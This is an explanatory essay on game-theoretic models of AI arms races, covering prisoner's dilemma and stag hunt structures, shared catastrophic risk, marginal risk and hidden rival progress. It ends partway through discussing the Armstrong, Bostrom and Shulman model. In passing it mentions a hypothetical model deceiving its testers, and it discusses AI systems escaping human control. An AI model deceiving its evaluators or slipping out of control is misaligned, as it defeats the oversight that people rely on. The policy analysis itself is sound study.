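# Information Asymmetry and Risk Perception in AI Arms Races, and Whether Raising Awareness Can Change the Game

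## How beliefs about risk and about rivals enter a race

In an AI race, companies or states compete to build powerful artificial intelligence before their rivals. Most writers on the subject have in mind either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace people at most or all work of economic or military importance, or superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability. The common worry is that developers in a hurry will test their systems less, and that a system that escapes human control could harm everyone, including rivals and bystanders. Racing means developing AI as fast as possible and accepting less safety work to stay ahead or catch up. Pacing means slowing development, though not necessarily stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

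By late 2026, the heads of two leading American rivals, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, had publicly agreed that AI development needs to slow down, ABC News reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Anthropic then put off training its next model until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). But in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations writes that competing incentives could still make a general slowdown unlikely.

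Some people may hurry to build a technology they fear because they underestimate the danger. Others may be unable to see how far their rivals have got, or may not know whether those rivals are afraid too. These are all problems of information, which suggests that sharing information could help. It is harder to tell whether sharing information about catastrophic risk can move the parties towards restraint, and researchers have mostly studied that question with game theory.

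### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

A game has players, the choices open to each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. The payoff is a number for how much the player values the outcome, all things considered. When the outcome is uncertain, the expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. An equilibrium is a combination of choices, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium need not be good for the players, and a game can have more than one.

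Two games come up often in writing on AI. In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both talk and end up worse off than if both had kept quiet. In the AI version, racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a race.

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses Rousseau's stag hunt to explain why states that are content with the status quo may still fail to cooperate. Hunters who stay together to trap a stag all eat well, but a hunter who expects the others to run off after a hare does better to chase one too. In an arms race with this structure, each state's best reply is to match what the others do, so there are two equilibria, one in which all show restraint and one in which all race. Every state prefers the first, but with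 no world government to enforce promises, they can get stuck in the second.

### A worked example

In a simple model, two evenly matched developers, A and B, each choose once whether to hold back or race, without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below leave out danger for now and list A's payoff first in each pair.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | 2, 10 |
| A races | 10, 2 | 5, 5 |

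The model can also include a shared risk, one that harms all parties whoever causes it. If anyone races, catastrophe follows with probability *p* and leaves everyone with 0. Every expected payoff that involves racing is therefore multiplied by 1 − *p*, while the payoff for mutual restraint stays at 6.

| Choices | A's expected payoff | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A races, B holds back | 10(1 − *p*) | 8 | 5 |
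| Both hold back | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Both race | 5(1 − *p*) | 4 | 2.5 |
| A holds back, B races | 2(1 − *p*) | 1.6 | 1 |

At *p* = 0.2 the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If B holds back, A gets 8 by racing and 6 by holding back. If B races, A gets 4 by racing and 1.6 by holding back. B's payoffs are the same. So both race and get 4 each, though they would get 6 each if both held back.

When *p* rises above 0.4, 10(1 − *p*) drops below 6. A developer that is sure of its rival's restraint then no longer wants to race, and the game becomes a stag hunt. At *p* = 0.5, for example, racing against a rival that holds back brings 5, which is less than the 6 each developer gets when both hold back. If the rival races, racing still brings 2.5, while holding back brings 1.

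Suppose *p* = 0.5 and A is unsure what B will do. Let *q* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. If A holds back, it gets 6 if B does too and 1 if B races, which averages 1 + 5*q*. If A races, it gets 5 if B holds back and 2.5 if B races, which averages 2.5 + 2.5*q*. Holding back is better only when *q* is above 0.6. In this game, a developer that sees a 50% chance of catastrophe, and would gladly hold back if its rival did, should still race unless it is more than 60% confident that the rival will hold back.

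This example contains two separate reasons to race. The temptation motive is the wish to gain an advantage over a rival that holds back, in which case racing yields 8 and holding back yields 6. The fear motive is the wish not to be left behind by a rival that races, in which case racing yields 4 and holding back yields 1.6. The temptation motive disappears once *p* passes 0.4, but the fear motive remains at any risk short of certainty, because 5(1 − *p*) is still larger than 2(1 − *p*).

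The fear does get easier to overcome. For *p* above 0.4, the confidence a developer needs is 3(1 − *p*)/(7*p* − 1), which comes to 77% at *p* = 0.45, 37.5% at *p* = 0.6 and 13% at *p* = 0.8. (All this assumes that a second racer adds no danger to what the first has already created. If it does add some, the fear motive can weaken too.)

International relations scholars have other names for the two motives. *Fear Factor* (Glaser, 2024) distinguishes greedy states from insecure ones. The standard advice is to deter a greedy state. An insecure state is harder to deal with, because the arms one side acquires for its own protection make the other side feel less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. Fear can also make people accept great danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials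 might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt?

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international framework for limiting the speed of AI development. They acknowledged that no company could realistically slow down alone. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 called this a classic prisoner's dilemma in *美媒：想慢但又怕被对手超越，美国AI公司陷入"囚徒困境"* (2026), which relayed a story from the American outlet Axios.

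It may be one, but the petition does not establish that. In both games, a player who slows down alone is worse off, and players wish everyone would slow down together. When Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing, he answered "I think so", according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). A player in a prisoner's dilemma could say the same and mean it. To tell the games apart, one would have to know what a company would do if it were certain that all its rivals had stopped and would stay stopped.

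Those who expect it to race anyway usually point to the size of the prize. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a state only months behind on AGI might be behind permanently. He argued that any arms-control agreement would therefore be extremely unstable, because breaking out of it would be too easy and too rewarding. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and concludes that they would sabotage each other, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

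*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives the dilemma formally. It defines each country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone always loses security. But the formula leaves out catastrophe, so the players never weigh that danger against their security, and no evidence of it could change the result.

When the payoffs in a race include catastrophe, the game depends on how large the catastrophe is. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND Corporation report, models two countries that each develop AGI at a baseline or an accelerated pace. Being first is worth *A* and being second *B*. A country at the baseline pace has a chance *x*, below one half, of beating an accelerating rival, and both countries lose *c* if either or both accelerate. Accelerating against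 a rival at the baseline pace therefore gains a country (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) before subtracting *c*. If this gain exceeds *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium alongside mutual acceleration. For example, if being first is worth 8 more than being second and acceleration raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 75%, the gain is 2, and any shared loss above 2 turns the dilemma into a coordination problem.

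Hunter Ash, a critic of the case for stopping, said the probability of catastrophe must be "well north of 50%" before restraint becomes the better choice. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, replies that the threshold depends on how bad catastrophe would be compared with how good winning would be. If winning is a gain of *W* over mutual restraint and catastrophe a loss of *D*, the threshold is *W*/(*W* + *D*). This is 50% when *W* and *D* are equal, 10% when catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% when it is ninety-nine times as bad. In the worked example, winning adds 4 to the 6 from restraint and catastrophe takes all 6 away, so the threshold is 4/10, or 0.4.

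That makes the value of winning as important as the probability of disaster, and people in charge may value winning very highly. One commenter on the essay observed that getting superintelligence quickly could determine whether an individual decision-maker dies of old age or lives more or less forever. The essay's author granted that this might influence the heads of AI companies, though not yet governments.

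The essay also correctly notes that making it worse to lose the race never turns a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. But it does mean that a developer needs more confidence in its rival before it will hold back, because misplaced trust would do it more harm. In the worked example at *p* = 0.5, if the developer left behind gets 0 instead of 2 even when no catastrophe occurs, the threshold stays at 0.4, but the confidence needed for restraint rises from 60% to 71%.

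Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the racers' premise that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that, if so, a race invites a pre-emptive attack by the side that expects to lose. It also produces a technology that could overwhelm its makers if they lose control of it, and at home it gives whoever runs the project power that no democracy could check. States that understood this would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. They add that to hold back, a state needs only a critical level of confidence that its rival will too. This level is well short of certainty, and it falls as racing becomes more dangerous.

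Their own example shows that a state may still need to be highly confident in its rival's restraint before it holds back itself. In this hypothetical, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not, an outcome it considers just as bad. The United States therefore builds, even though it is 80% sure that China would not build if America held back.

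*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) most directly challenges the hopeful reading. It models a race that has already begun, in which each side decides when to deploy and assumes the other will accelerate. Because a catastrophe would hit leader and follower alike, its harm counts equally against going first and going second, so greater danger deters neither side. Tan finds that greater danger even widens the range of conditions under which rational players deploy at an expected loss, and predicts that "warning shots", meaning disasters short of extinction, will fail to slow the race.

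Tan says the argument differs from the RAND model in its starting point, because Abraham and colleagues describe players who can still choose whether to race. In the worked example, Tan's argument corresponds to the column in which B races, where A should race at any *p*. This conclusion holds only as long as A believes that B races.

Whether it is may depend partly on A. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues, with some stated uncertainty, that the incentives favour racing only if the opponent races too, and that a country which starts racing changes how its opponent sees the situation. Believing that a race is inevitable could then bring one about. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) illustrates how two parties might drift into such a position. Two neighbours who like candles share a house that may be extremely flammable. For years they have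 lit tiny candles without harm, but then the shops stock only very large ones. Each neighbour would stop if the other did, but each expects the other to carry on out of habit and reasons that, if the house is going to burn down anyway, they might as well enjoy the candlelight.

The best choice can also differ between the two players. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between pausing and racing, where a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control. If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes all, and there is little technological uncertainty, the paper's formulas make the game a stag hunt once each state considers losing control about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. At about 8.9 times, each state pauses whatever the other does, because in this model a state that pauses may still win, and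 win safely. When one state is ahead, under some conditions the leader prefers to pause and the laggard prefers to race.

So the label depends on how bad leaders think a catastrophe would be, how much they want to win, and how sure they are that the rival will race regardless. Roussel and colleagues stress that states act on the danger they perceive, whatever the real danger is.

### Three gaps in knowledge

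In the worked example, both developers had the same *p*, and each knew that the other shared it. Real developers have private information about their own systems, plans and fears. This information asymmetry can create three different gaps, and a warning that closes one may leave the others open.

Each party acts on its perceived risk, the probability it assigns to catastrophe, which may be far from the true probability. Evidence of how dangerous the technology is, or hazard information, can change this estimate, which is *p* in the example. It matters most when it moves *p* across the 0.4 threshold. A warning that raises a developer's estimate from 0.1 to 0.3 may alarm its staff and still leave racing as its best choice.

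**The rival's progress.** The figures 10, 5 and 2 apply when the developers are evenly matched. They change for a developer that believes it is far ahead or hopelessly behind. To judge its position, a developer needs capability information, which is knowledge of how advanced the other party's AI is. Racing tends to make this information scarcer, since competitors have reason to keep their work secret.

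How much a worried developer can trust its rival to hold back depends on how dangerous it believes the rival thinks the race is. Suppose that both developers put the danger at 0.5, but each believes the other puts it at 0.2. A developer that puts the danger at 0.2 races whatever its rival does, so each expects the other to race, and races too. Both are wrong about the other's view, but neither will discover this by watching, because each sees the other race as it expected.

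Telling A that B is worried might not be enough. If A thinks B still sees A as a careless developer, A will expect B to race out of fear, and will race in turn. The same doubt can reappear one level up. Common knowledge, which everyone knows, knows that the others know, and so on without end, removes the doubt altogether. Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will keep favouring acceleration until there are ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks. Even this would only make restraint possible. At *p* = 0.5, mutual racing is still an equilibrium even with common knowledge, and the parties would need a way to settle on the better equilibrium.

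Two laboratories can disagree about the danger because they have seen different evidence. One may have watched its model deceive its testers while the other has seen nothing of the kind. Sharing the test results could bring their estimates together, provided the recipient believes them. It may not, since a developer gains when its rival slows down. But two laboratories can also read the same results and put the risk at 10% and 50%. Abraham and colleagues list these as separate limitations of their model, one concerning private information and the other "differing perceptions based on the same information". Sharing more evidence does little to resolve the second kind of disagreement, beyond showing both sides that it exists. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that such disagreement is likely even among people who are trying to act responsibly.

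Formal models can show which beliefs would be enough to produce racing or restraint, but not which beliefs anyone holds. Experiments and simulations show how people behave when researchers vary the conditions, usually for small stakes. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), for instance, participants took the unsafe option more often when they were behind or when their opponent had just taken it. Surveys and persuasion studies can measure perceived risk and what shifts it. Earlier arms races and the recent conduct of AI companies and governments show what parties did when the stakes were real, but so many causes were at work that the effect of any one warning is hard to isolate.

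## Models in which all sides agree on the risk

If a warning succeeded completely, every developer would estimate the same level of danger and know that the others did too. In the worked example, this agreement can make restraint possible but cannot rule out a race. That example, however, lets each developer decide only once. Real developers can speed up, slow down and respond to one another while safety research continues. Several recent models include some of these features and keep the assumption that everyone agrees on the danger. Their results differ on whether greater danger slows a race, mostly because their assumptions differ about how much risk one party can remove by holding back alone.

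### A race against a moving safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two profit-seeking firms that can change their speed of development at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing at full speed). A firm's capability is the total of its past progress, and the frontier is the leading firm's capability. Safety research and better-prepared institutions push a safety threshold forward at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1. Firms that develop at speed *g* can stay on the threshold indefinitely, while racing firms move further and further beyond it.

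There is no danger up to the threshold. Beyond it, a disaster can happen at any moment, at a rate called the hazard, and would permanently end both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, each unit of capability a firm adds raises its own profit at a proportional rate α, and each unit its rival adds lowers that profit at a smaller rate β. Both profits therefore grow at the rate α − β when the firms advance together. Both firms know the hazard and can see each other's capability.

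In this model, racing means moving at speed 1 at all times. Under pacing, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader may wait for it. Once the firms are level, they move along the threshold at speed *g*. If they are slightly beyond it, they pause until safety catches up. Fudenberg and Koh ask when each pattern is an equilibrium from every possible starting point.

The answer depends on two cutoffs. If both firms race instead of keeping to the threshold, each moves faster by 1 − *g*, which adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to the growth of its profits. This is the lower cutoff, and when the hazard is below it, both firms prefer to race even after accounting for the risk of disaster. The higher cutoff applies to a leader whose rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to the threshold, it loses (1 − *g*)α of profit growth, because its own progress slows while its rival's continues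 to hurt it. Slowing also lets it escape the hazard for a while, so it is worthwhile only if the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)α.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. The table below applies the paper's formulas to constant hazards of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.2, which mean a 26%, 50% and 70% chance of disaster in each unit of time spent beyond the threshold. Payoffs are per unit of initial profit, with a discount rate of 3. (The discount rate affects the payoffs but, when the hazard is constant, not the cutoffs.)

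| Hazard | Both race | Both keep to the threshold | Leader keeps to the threshold, rival races far behind | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Racing only |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Pacing only |

At a hazard of 0.3, the firms race even though a race that never stops is certain to end in disaster, because they value the early profits more than a safe but slower future. At 0.7, the game resembles a stag hunt. Both firms would do better by pacing, but a leader that slows down does worse than if it had raced when its rival never slows down. At 1.2, a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does, so universal racing is no longer an equilibrium.

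In this model, raising awareness can help prevent a race, as its advocates hope. A warning that raised both firms' estimates from 0.3 to 0.7 would make restraint possible, and one that raised them to 1.2 would remove the racing equilibrium. In the middle region, firms can also sustain restraint by each threatening to race for ever if the other starts racing, though this becomes harder when they can hide their progress.

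The warning has to come before the frontier is too far beyond the threshold. Otherwise the firms race on, because they would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up and would be exposed to danger in the meantime. In the example, evenly matched firms facing a hazard of 0.7 pause only if safety will catch up within about 0.07 units of time. At a hazard of 1.2, they will wait up to about 0.19. These waits are short partly because a discount rate of 3 makes the firms very impatient, but there is a limit to how long they will wait at lower rates too.

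Faster safety research can have the same effect as a more frightening warning. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, so a hazard of 0.3 now allows pacing and a hazard of 0.7 rules out universal racing. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about their lost profits, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also weighed the harm a disaster does to everyone else.

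Two months earlier, the same economists had found an even more hopeful result. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the danger comes only from advancing the technology, a firm that stops cannot restart, and each firm sees at once when the other stops. If another month of work would raise a firm's profits by 2% but carry a 3% chance of ruin, the firm would rather stop, as long as its rival stops too. It can safely go first, because the rival will see it stop, face the same trade-off and stop as well. Each firm can work this out in advance, so every equilibrium ends the race by the time the monthly chance of ruin exceeds the monthly growth in profits. The bad equilibrium of the stag hunt therefore disappears when firms agree on the danger, trust each other to be rational and see each other's moves immediately.

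### Why a worse catastrophe might deter nobody

Tan's model of a race already under way gives the opposite result. The side that deploys AGI first pays a cost *I* and, if the system is safe, wins a prize *V*. The other side gets nothing. If the system is unsafe, each side loses *D*. With a 50% chance of safety, a prize of 100 and a deployment cost of 10, the expected payoffs are as follows.

| Cost of catastrophe to each side | Deploying first | Letting the rival deploy first | Advantage of deploying first |
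|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −10 | −50 | 40 |
| 1,000 | −460 | −500 | 40 |

A catastrophe ten times as bad makes going first and going second both far worse but leaves the gap between them at 40. If π is the chance of safety, going first beats going second whenever *V* exceeds *I*/π, which is 20 here, regardless of *D*. But the side that deploys expects to gain from it only when *V* exceeds 20 + *D*, which is 120 in the upper row and 1,020 in the lower one. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region". In it, each side rushes to deploy even though it expects to lose by doing so. Only the second threshold rises with *D*, so a worse catastrophe widens the region.

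The result holds because each side can only deploy first or let its rival do so, and the rival's system is exactly as likely to fail. Safety improves with research time in the model, but Tan compares the leader and the follower at the same moment, so a side that steps back gains no safety. A nuclear standoff is different, as the paper points out, because a state that does not attack expects to survive. In that case, a more destructive war raises the threshold for striking first.

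Tan assumes that the rival will accelerate, which leaves out the option of mutual waiting. Suppose instead that both sides could wait and that each would then get 0. With *D* at 100 and a prize of 150, a side that deployed against a waiting rival would expect to gain 15, so it would deploy whatever the rival did. With *D* at 1,000, it would expect to lose 435, so it would wait if it trusted the rival to wait. The greater danger would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. With this option, the widening suicide region becomes a widening range of cases in which mutual restraint could hold.

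The argument also applies more to how bad a catastrophe would be than to how likely it is, because *I*/π still depends on the chance of safety. If that chance fell from 50% to 5%, the prize would have to exceed 200 for going first to be better than going second. With a prize of 100, each side would rather let the other go first. Tan's prediction that warning shots will fail assumes that they raise estimates of *D*. A warning shot could stop even this race if it convinced both sides that their own systems would almost certainly fail.

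Other work suggests that the trap also arises outside Tan's set-up. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms race when the market is larger than a critical size, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

Tan's two remedies change the payoffs directly. Private liability makes the deployer pay a penalty that its rival does not share, so this cost no longer cancels out. In the example with *D* at 100, a penalty of 200 raises the threshold for going first from 20 to 220, the point at which deployment is worth the risk for both sides combined. In general, the penalty must be twice *D* because the deployer endangers both sides.

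Nobody could collect such a penalty after human extinction, so Tan proposes that developers pay a deposit in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not harm follows. (The figure of 200 applies if the developer loses the money only when its system fails. If the loss were certain, 100 would be enough.) Tan concedes that no company or state could put up twice the cost of global ruin, but argues that a smaller deposit would still discourage some unsafe deployment.

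Prize-sharing gives the runner-up a fraction *S* of the prize, which raises the threshold for going first to *I*/(π(1 − 2*S*)). In the example, a share of about 45% has the same effect as the penalty of 200. If *D* is 1,000, a share of 49.5% is needed to close the region. An equal split removes the advantage of going first. One way to arrange prize-sharing is a windfall clause, an advance promise to share extraordinary profits from AI. But the winner would have to keep its promise when, under the model's assumptions, nobody could force it to.

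*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a third arrangement. An intermediary would help AI labs share computing power and data, which speeds up progress, and would charge a fee to cover the added risk. In the paper's analysis, the scheme closes the suicide region in finite time, but it would have to start before progress becomes too rapid.

None of these remedies works by telling developers how dangerous AI is. Awareness could still help indirectly, by persuading somebody to impose the liability or negotiate the sharing. Tan concedes that a warning shot could help if it were severe enough to make governments do so.

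### When restraint can hold

In the earlier example from the RAND model, mutual restraint required a shared loss above 2. Abraham and colleagues also consider a version with many rounds. In each round, the countries choose their pace again and AGI may arrive. Until it does, they collect interim returns from ordinary progress in AI. If one country accelerates, the other can respond by accelerating from the next round onwards.

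A country that abandons restraint then gains an advantage for only one round. If interim returns are the same at either pace and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the shared loss must exceed only 0.2 to sustain restraint, down from 2. At a 50% chance, it must exceed 1. The same fear of catastrophe therefore supports restraint more easily while AGI still seems far off. It also helps if being second is nearly as good as being first, if speeding up does little to improve the odds of winning, or if steady development brings higher returns in the meantime. All this depends on each country noticing when the other speeds up.

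Roussel and colleagues ask how costly a loss of control must be before a state prefers a moratorium. They measure that cost, *C*, against the value of a safe win, which they set at 1. Each state has two thresholds, one for a rival that pauses and a higher one for a rival that races. They depend on the following quantities:

- *k*, the chance that a state which wins by racing loses control, set at 15%
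- *W*, the advantage of winning over losing safely, from 0 (none) to 1 (winner takes all)
- σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence
- *L*, the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

A state pauses alongside a pausing rival if *C* is at least (*W*/*k*)(1 − exp(−*k*/σ))*L* − 1. It pauses even against a racing rival if *C* is at least ((1 − *k*)*W*/*k*)(exp(*k*/σ) − 1)*L* − 1. With *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas give these thresholds.

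| State | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched with its rival | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Leader with a 90% chance of winning | at any cost | 1.0 |
| Laggard with a 10% chance of winning | 3.7 | 16.8 |

Comparing the two states' thresholds produces four "strategic worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, each pauses only if it expects the other to, as in the stag hunt. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. In Safe Harmony, both pause.

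As *C* rises, evenly matched states pass from Preemption through Trust to Safe Harmony. When one state has a 90% chance of winning, there is no Trust stage. Both states race when *C* is below about 1, and both pause when it is above 3.7. In between, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races. A warning strong enough to make the leader pause may therefore be too weak to make the laggard pause, because the laggard has little hope of winning unless it cuts corners on safety.

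Restraint also becomes easier when winning matters less or when nobody knows what it takes to win. For evenly matched states, reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers one threshold from 1.6 to 0.8 and the other from 8.9 to 5.9. Doubling σ instead lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2.

### Total risk and marginal risk

Many of these differences come from the marginal risk, which warnings about AI seldom mention. This is how much one party adds to the total risk by racing, given what the others do. The total risk is the chance of catastrophe given everyone's actions. In the original worked example, a single racer created all of the risk and a second added none, so the fear motive remained at any *p* below 1.

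Suppose instead that the risk is 50% if one developer races and 85% if both do. Only the payoff for mutual racing differs from the earlier example at *p* = 0.5. It falls from 2.5 to 5 × 0.15 = 0.75, less than the 1 a developer gets by holding back while its rival races. Holding back is now best whatever the rival does, even though a developer that holds back alone still gets far less than its rival. The next table compares this case with two others.

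| Risk with one racer | Risk with two | Holding back against a racer | Racing against a racer | Confidence in the rival needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 2.5 | 60% |
| 50% | 75% | 1 | 1.25 | 20% |
| 50% | 85% | 1 | 0.75 | none |

The middle row describes two developers that each run a separate 50% risk of causing a catastrophe. This does not quite remove the fear motive, but a developer now needs to be only 20% confident that its rival will hold back, instead of 60%. For the combined risk to reach 85%, the developers would have to make each other more dangerous, for instance by cutting more corners when a rival is close behind. With these payoffs, holding back becomes the best reply to racing only if the second racer would eliminate more than 60% of the remaining chance of survival.

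In Tan's model, a side that lets its rival deploy first does not reduce the risk, so no catastrophe is bad enough to make it step back. Abraham and colleagues likewise assume that the full shared loss applies as soon as one country accelerates, so mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium in their one-round game however large that loss is. They list this assumption among the model's limitations and say that the game would change if a second accelerating country increased the danger.

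In the moratorium model, the second state to race does add some risk, because a state that pauses might still win safely. If the states are evenly matched and σ is 0.1, the first to race raises the chance of catastrophe from zero to 12.3%, and the second raises it to 15%. Because the second adds only 2.7 percentage points, Roussel and colleagues' threshold rises from 1.6 when the rival pauses to 8.9 when it races.

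Position in the race also matters. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, only the frontier creates danger, so the hazard falls only if the leader slows down. When the hazard passes the upper cutoff, the leader has a reason to slow down unilaterally. Fudenberg and Koh's follower is in much the same position as Tan's, since slowing down would reduce its profit without making anyone safer.

Greater danger deters a party from racing to the extent that its own restraint would reduce that danger. A warning about total risk can remove a party's temptation to race when its rival holds back. To weaken the party's fear of a rival that races, the warning would also have to show that joining the race would substantially increase the danger.

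Whether a second racer adds to the risk is an open question, and these models assume an answer rather than measure it. If the danger comes from a flaw that all developers' methods share, a second racer may do little more than bring the danger sooner. It adds more if each developer has a separate risk of causing an accident, or if competition makes the leader hurry.

Even developers that knew the marginal risk exactly might not give it full weight, because much of the harm would fall on others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the size of this effect with a model of three labs. The labs go through a takeoff period that runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the stakes of all three, but each lab considers only its own stake. Arriving early also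 improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize.

In the baseline case, the racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all moved at the pace that maximized their joint profits, they would take 69 months and face a 6% chance. A racing lab will accept one more month of delay only if that month removes 33 times as much hazard as the labs would require if they decided together.

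Gan then removes the causes of racing one at a time. If each lab fully counted the risk that its own research adds but still competed for the prize, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 33%. If the labs ignored the harm to others but the prize no longer depended on speed, the chance would fall from 75% to 12%. These figures are not forecasts, because Gan took the 75% from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the competition so that the labs would race at the assumed pace. The calculation shows how strong the competition would have to be to keep labs racing despite a risk they all agree on.

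Sharing capability findings would help more in this model. If all three labs published theirs immediately, any research would move them forward together, and none could get ahead. Gan finds that the labs would then choose the same slow pace as under a common rule. In practice, labs publish late and keep some of their research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they release.

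## Models in which rivals' progress is hidden

In the models so far, developers agreed on the danger and could see how far their rivals had got. Real AI companies see only part of their rivals' progress. They can try out a rival's deployed models, but the rival may have more capable ones in-house. In Gan's model, labs slowed down when they published their findings, because nobody could then get ahead. Capability information in the narrower sense doesn't stop anyone from getting ahead, because it shows a developer how large the gap is without changing it.

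Whether knowing rivals' progress makes a race safer depends a good deal on what developers can do with that knowledge. They may use it to judge how much they must cut back on safety to win, or to check that a rival has kept to a slower pace.

### A race that the highest score wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents a model of an AI race that later authors still build on. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level.

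A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* measures the teams' enmity. When *e* is 0, teams do not mind who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large µ means that ability counts for more than corner-cutting, since a team can gain at most 1 point by dropping its precautions. Every team knows these rules, including how precautions affect the risk, but a team may not know its own capability or anyone else's.

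Suppose two teams can see each other's capability. The leader would like to be careful, but every precaution lowers its score and makes it easier to overtake. If the leader is ahead by Δ and sets its safety at *s*, the laggard can overtake by setting its own safety just below *s* − Δ, and would then succeed with roughly that probability. If the laggard lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is therefore better for the laggard when *es* is larger than Δ. The leader sets its safety at Δ/*e*, the highest level at which the laggard gains nothing by overtaking. If its lead is larger than *e*, it can choose complete safety.

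With an enmity of 0.8 and a narrow lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75%. Had it chosen 0.5, the laggard could have overtaken it with a safety level just under 0.3 and received a payoff of almost 0.3, compared with 0.1 for letting the leader win. With a wide lead of 0.6, the leader can set its safety at 0.75, and the chance of disaster drops to 25%. With a lead of 0.8 or more, there is no risk. The leader cuts corners here purely from the fear motive, because the laggard would otherwise pass it.

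### Why knowing more raises the average risk

Nobody can tell how large the lead will be before the capabilities are known, so Armstrong and colleagues average the risk over all possible leads. They compare the risk when no team knows any capability, when each team knows only its own, and when every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 0.8.

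| Range of capability (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
| 2 | 0% | 27% | 35% |
| 4 | 0% | 7% | 19% |

In every row, the race is safest when the teams know nothing. When µ is 2, such a team can raise its chance of winning by about 5 percentage points by cutting its safety by 0.1. It values a safe win of its own 0.8 more than a safe win by its rival, so the higher chance of winning adds 0.04 to its expected payoff. But the team wins half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster 10 percentage points more likely, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.05. The loss is larger than the gain, so the team keeps all its precautions.

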